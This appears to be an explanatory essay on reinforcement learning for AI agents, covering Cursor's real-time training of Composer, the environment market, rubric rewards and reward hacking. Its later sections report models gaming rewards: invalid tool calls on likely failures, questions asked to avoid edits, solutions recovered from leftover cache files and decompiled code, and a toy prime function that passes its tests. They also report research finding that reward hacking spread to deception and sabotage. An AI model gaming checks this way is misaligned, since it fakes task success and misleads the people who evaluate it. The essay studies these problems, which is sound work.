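Training on the reconstructed reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's score to 27.0%, close to the 28.5% it reached with the original reasoning. On 50 of the tasks, asking a model to judge the reasoning as a whole brought no improvement, while checking each problem and plan separately raised the score from 31.3% to 37.3%.

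Averaged across eight measures, the reconstructed reasoning gave the 4-billion-parameter model 68% of the benefit of the original reasoning, and gave a 9-billion-parameter model 64%. Both models got worse on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where they sometimes failed to submit a final answer. The averages count these declines as zero, and counting them in full lowers the averages to about 61% and 52%.

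Zhu and colleagues took the records in this experiment from an AI agent and removed its reasoning, so they could compare the reconstruction with the original. They didn't test the method on human clicks or code changes. The reasoning behind those might be harder to reconstruct, because the writer learned from DeepSeek's way of reasoning, and a person may have acted on knowledge that isn't in the record.

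### A coding model that learns from its users

Cursor also trains Composer on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's parameters. If the new version does well enough on a set of tests, Cursor releases it.

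The main attraction is that the users are real. Cursor can copy a programmer's computer quite well for training, but simulating the programmer is much harder. The rewards are also close to what Silver and Sutton call grounded, since users react after seeing what the model did.

In a comparison on live users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. These improvements are small and were measured by the company that sells the product, and an edit can stay in the code because nobody has noticed a mistake in it.

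Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. At first, Cursor threw away any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to avoid a bad reward by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

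Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, so each exploit works as a bug report. But users may not be much annoyed when the model asks a question instead of editing code, and Cursor caught that exploit by monitoring how often the model made edits.

This is still a long way from a lifelong stream of experience. Cursor pools short interactions from many users and uses them to make one model slightly better for everybody. Most of these interactions bring feedback within an hour. No agent follows a single project for months and learns from how its early decisions turned out. The signal is also so noisy that each update needs a large batch of data, which an agent with a single stream wouldn't have. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, and is exploring versions that learn from one organisation's work.

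### The market for practice worlds

Most training still takes place in environments that people build for the purpose. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI. They describe a typical product as a copy of some software plus a set of tasks. For example, a copy of Airbnb might come with a program that checks answers and the task of finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and tasks based on office work, such as expense reports and spreadsheets, were growing fast.

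| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About \$20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About \$300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually \$200 to \$2,000, rarely \$20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |
| One company's contract with a laboratory | Often more than \$1 million a quarter |

The figure for ordinary websites comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which also reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, 300 would cost \$6 million. A laboratory pays for a website once and can reuse it to train later models.

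*The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on environments over the following year. That would still be small compared with computing costs, since OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development was about \$19 billion.

Mechanize, which sells environments, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories should pay more for each task. It assumes 64 attempts at a task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and \$15 per million tokens, which comes to \$480 per training run. Using the task in five runs would cost \$2,400 in computing, so a badly made task wastes far more than its price. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. With 16 attempts per task, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the five runs would cost \$600.

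Many of Barber and Denain's interviewees also sell environments, so they have reason to stress how hard the work is. They say a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, so buyers often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, another expert may have to solve the task without help to show that it is possible. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about how to make sure contractors weren't using language models, which would fill the tasks with what models already know.

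The old annotation companies now sell environments as well. Among them are Mercor, Turing, Handshake and Surge, which supplied some of the problems in GSM8K. They can staff a large project faster than most laboratories can. The laboratories also employ their own teams, partly to avoid paying the companies' margins and to keep their plans secret.

### Tasks that models build

Developers are trying to automate this work too. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one method, an agent receives a working program and a large set of tests, both written by people, and creates a task by deleting one feature while keeping the rest working. Composer must then write the feature again, and the tests for that feature supply the reward.

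Some of these tasks leaked information about the solution. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. In another, it found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools, but has not published how many of its tasks had similar flaws.

Error rates for generated environments are hard to find. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does" is use AI to produce "a buggy website which isn't useful". R-Zero's mathematics questions, which are much simpler, give some idea of the risk, since most were invalid by the fifth round. A simulated website has more parts that can go wrong, and a model trained on a faulty website learns how that faulty version behaves.

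### Marking open-ended work with rubrics

A test suite can't measure whether legal or medical advice is good, so for such tasks developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A language model checks which criteria the response meets, and a program adds up the points.

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. An expert might write these criteria:

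| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the rule that applies to the deposit | +8 |
| Explains what evidence of the flat's condition the tenant needs | +5 |
| Gives the deadline for a claim | +3 |
| Tells the tenant to stop paying rent, without mentioning the risk | −7 |

The best possible score is 16. A response that states the rule and the deadline but gives the bad advice about rent gets 8 + 3 − 7 = 4 points, or 25%. Without the bad advice, it would get 11 points, or 69%. Reinforcement learning can use this percentage as the reward, so the model learns from partial success as well as from perfect answers.

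*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest published sets of this kind, with 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions in law and finance. The 182 professionals recruited for it based the questions on their own work, and other experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Applying the criteria to responses was harder. Two experts marking the same responses reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, which is far from perfect agreement, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.61). Akyürek and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells expert data and benefits if laboratories believe they need it.

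Rubrics can be expensive. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid each expert between \$44 and \$74 per question to write a reference answer and criteria for a set of Chinese legal questions. Three experts worked on each of 872 questions, at a total cost of about \$154,000. After quality checks, 649 questions and 12,337 criteria remained, so the average cost was about \$237 per remaining question and \$12.50 per remaining criterion. The cost per criterion was nearly ten times the \$1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for a human preference pair.

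The shortage of experts also keeps these sets small. *ProfBench* (2025) covers just 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, because each one takes a long time and few people with both a doctorate and industry experience are available. A model can write the criteria instead. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prompts a model to act as an expert with at least 15 years in the field and zero tolerance for plausible mistakes. This costs very little, but telling a model to be an expert doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, so its criteria are likely to miss the errors it would make itself.

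Yang and colleagues place rubrics at L1 on their ladder because criteria written by people can be used to score any number of responses. This is true of general criteria such as clarity, but *LexRubric* averages 19 criteria per question, most of them useless for any other question. In practice, writing such a rubric is like writing an answer key, but takes much longer.

Models can also exploit rubrics, for example by listing every document a tenant could need without identifying which ones matter. *FinProBench* (2026) tries to prevent this by penalizing disastrous mistakes and by making criteria depend on one another, so that a financial answer earns later points only if the intermediate results are consistent with it.

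### Passing the tests without doing the task

The same problem is easiest to see in code. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests check that 7 and 11 are prime and that 9 and 12 are not. This function passes all four:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (7, 11)
```

A prime-checking program that is wrong about 2, 3, 5 and every prime above 11 can pass its tests and get the same reward as a correct solution. If it is the only attempt in its group to pass, GRPO makes this kind of answer much more likely. Developers usually call this reward hacking.

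Hidden tests with other numbers would catch this function. But an agent with access to a whole computer may be able to edit the tests, or make the program report success before the tests run. When the task is to fix a bug in an old version of a real project, the agent can sometimes look up the developers' fix in a later version. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment, and said achieving it usually takes many rounds of repair. They also thought models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year.

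The damage may go beyond bad code. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers told a pretrained model about ways to game its rewards before training it on real programming tasks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and sabotage, though the training was not meant to teach either. Strict instructions not to cheat made the deception and sabotage worse.

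In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still exploits them, but the habit spreads much less to other behaviour. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to break rules in general, and with permission, exploiting the tests no longer breaks a rule.

Inoculation doesn't repair the tests, so the model may still learn to write functions like the one above. It may also be an incomplete remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) presents evidence that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it appears only in contexts that resemble the original training. A developer who tested the model only in other contexts would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.
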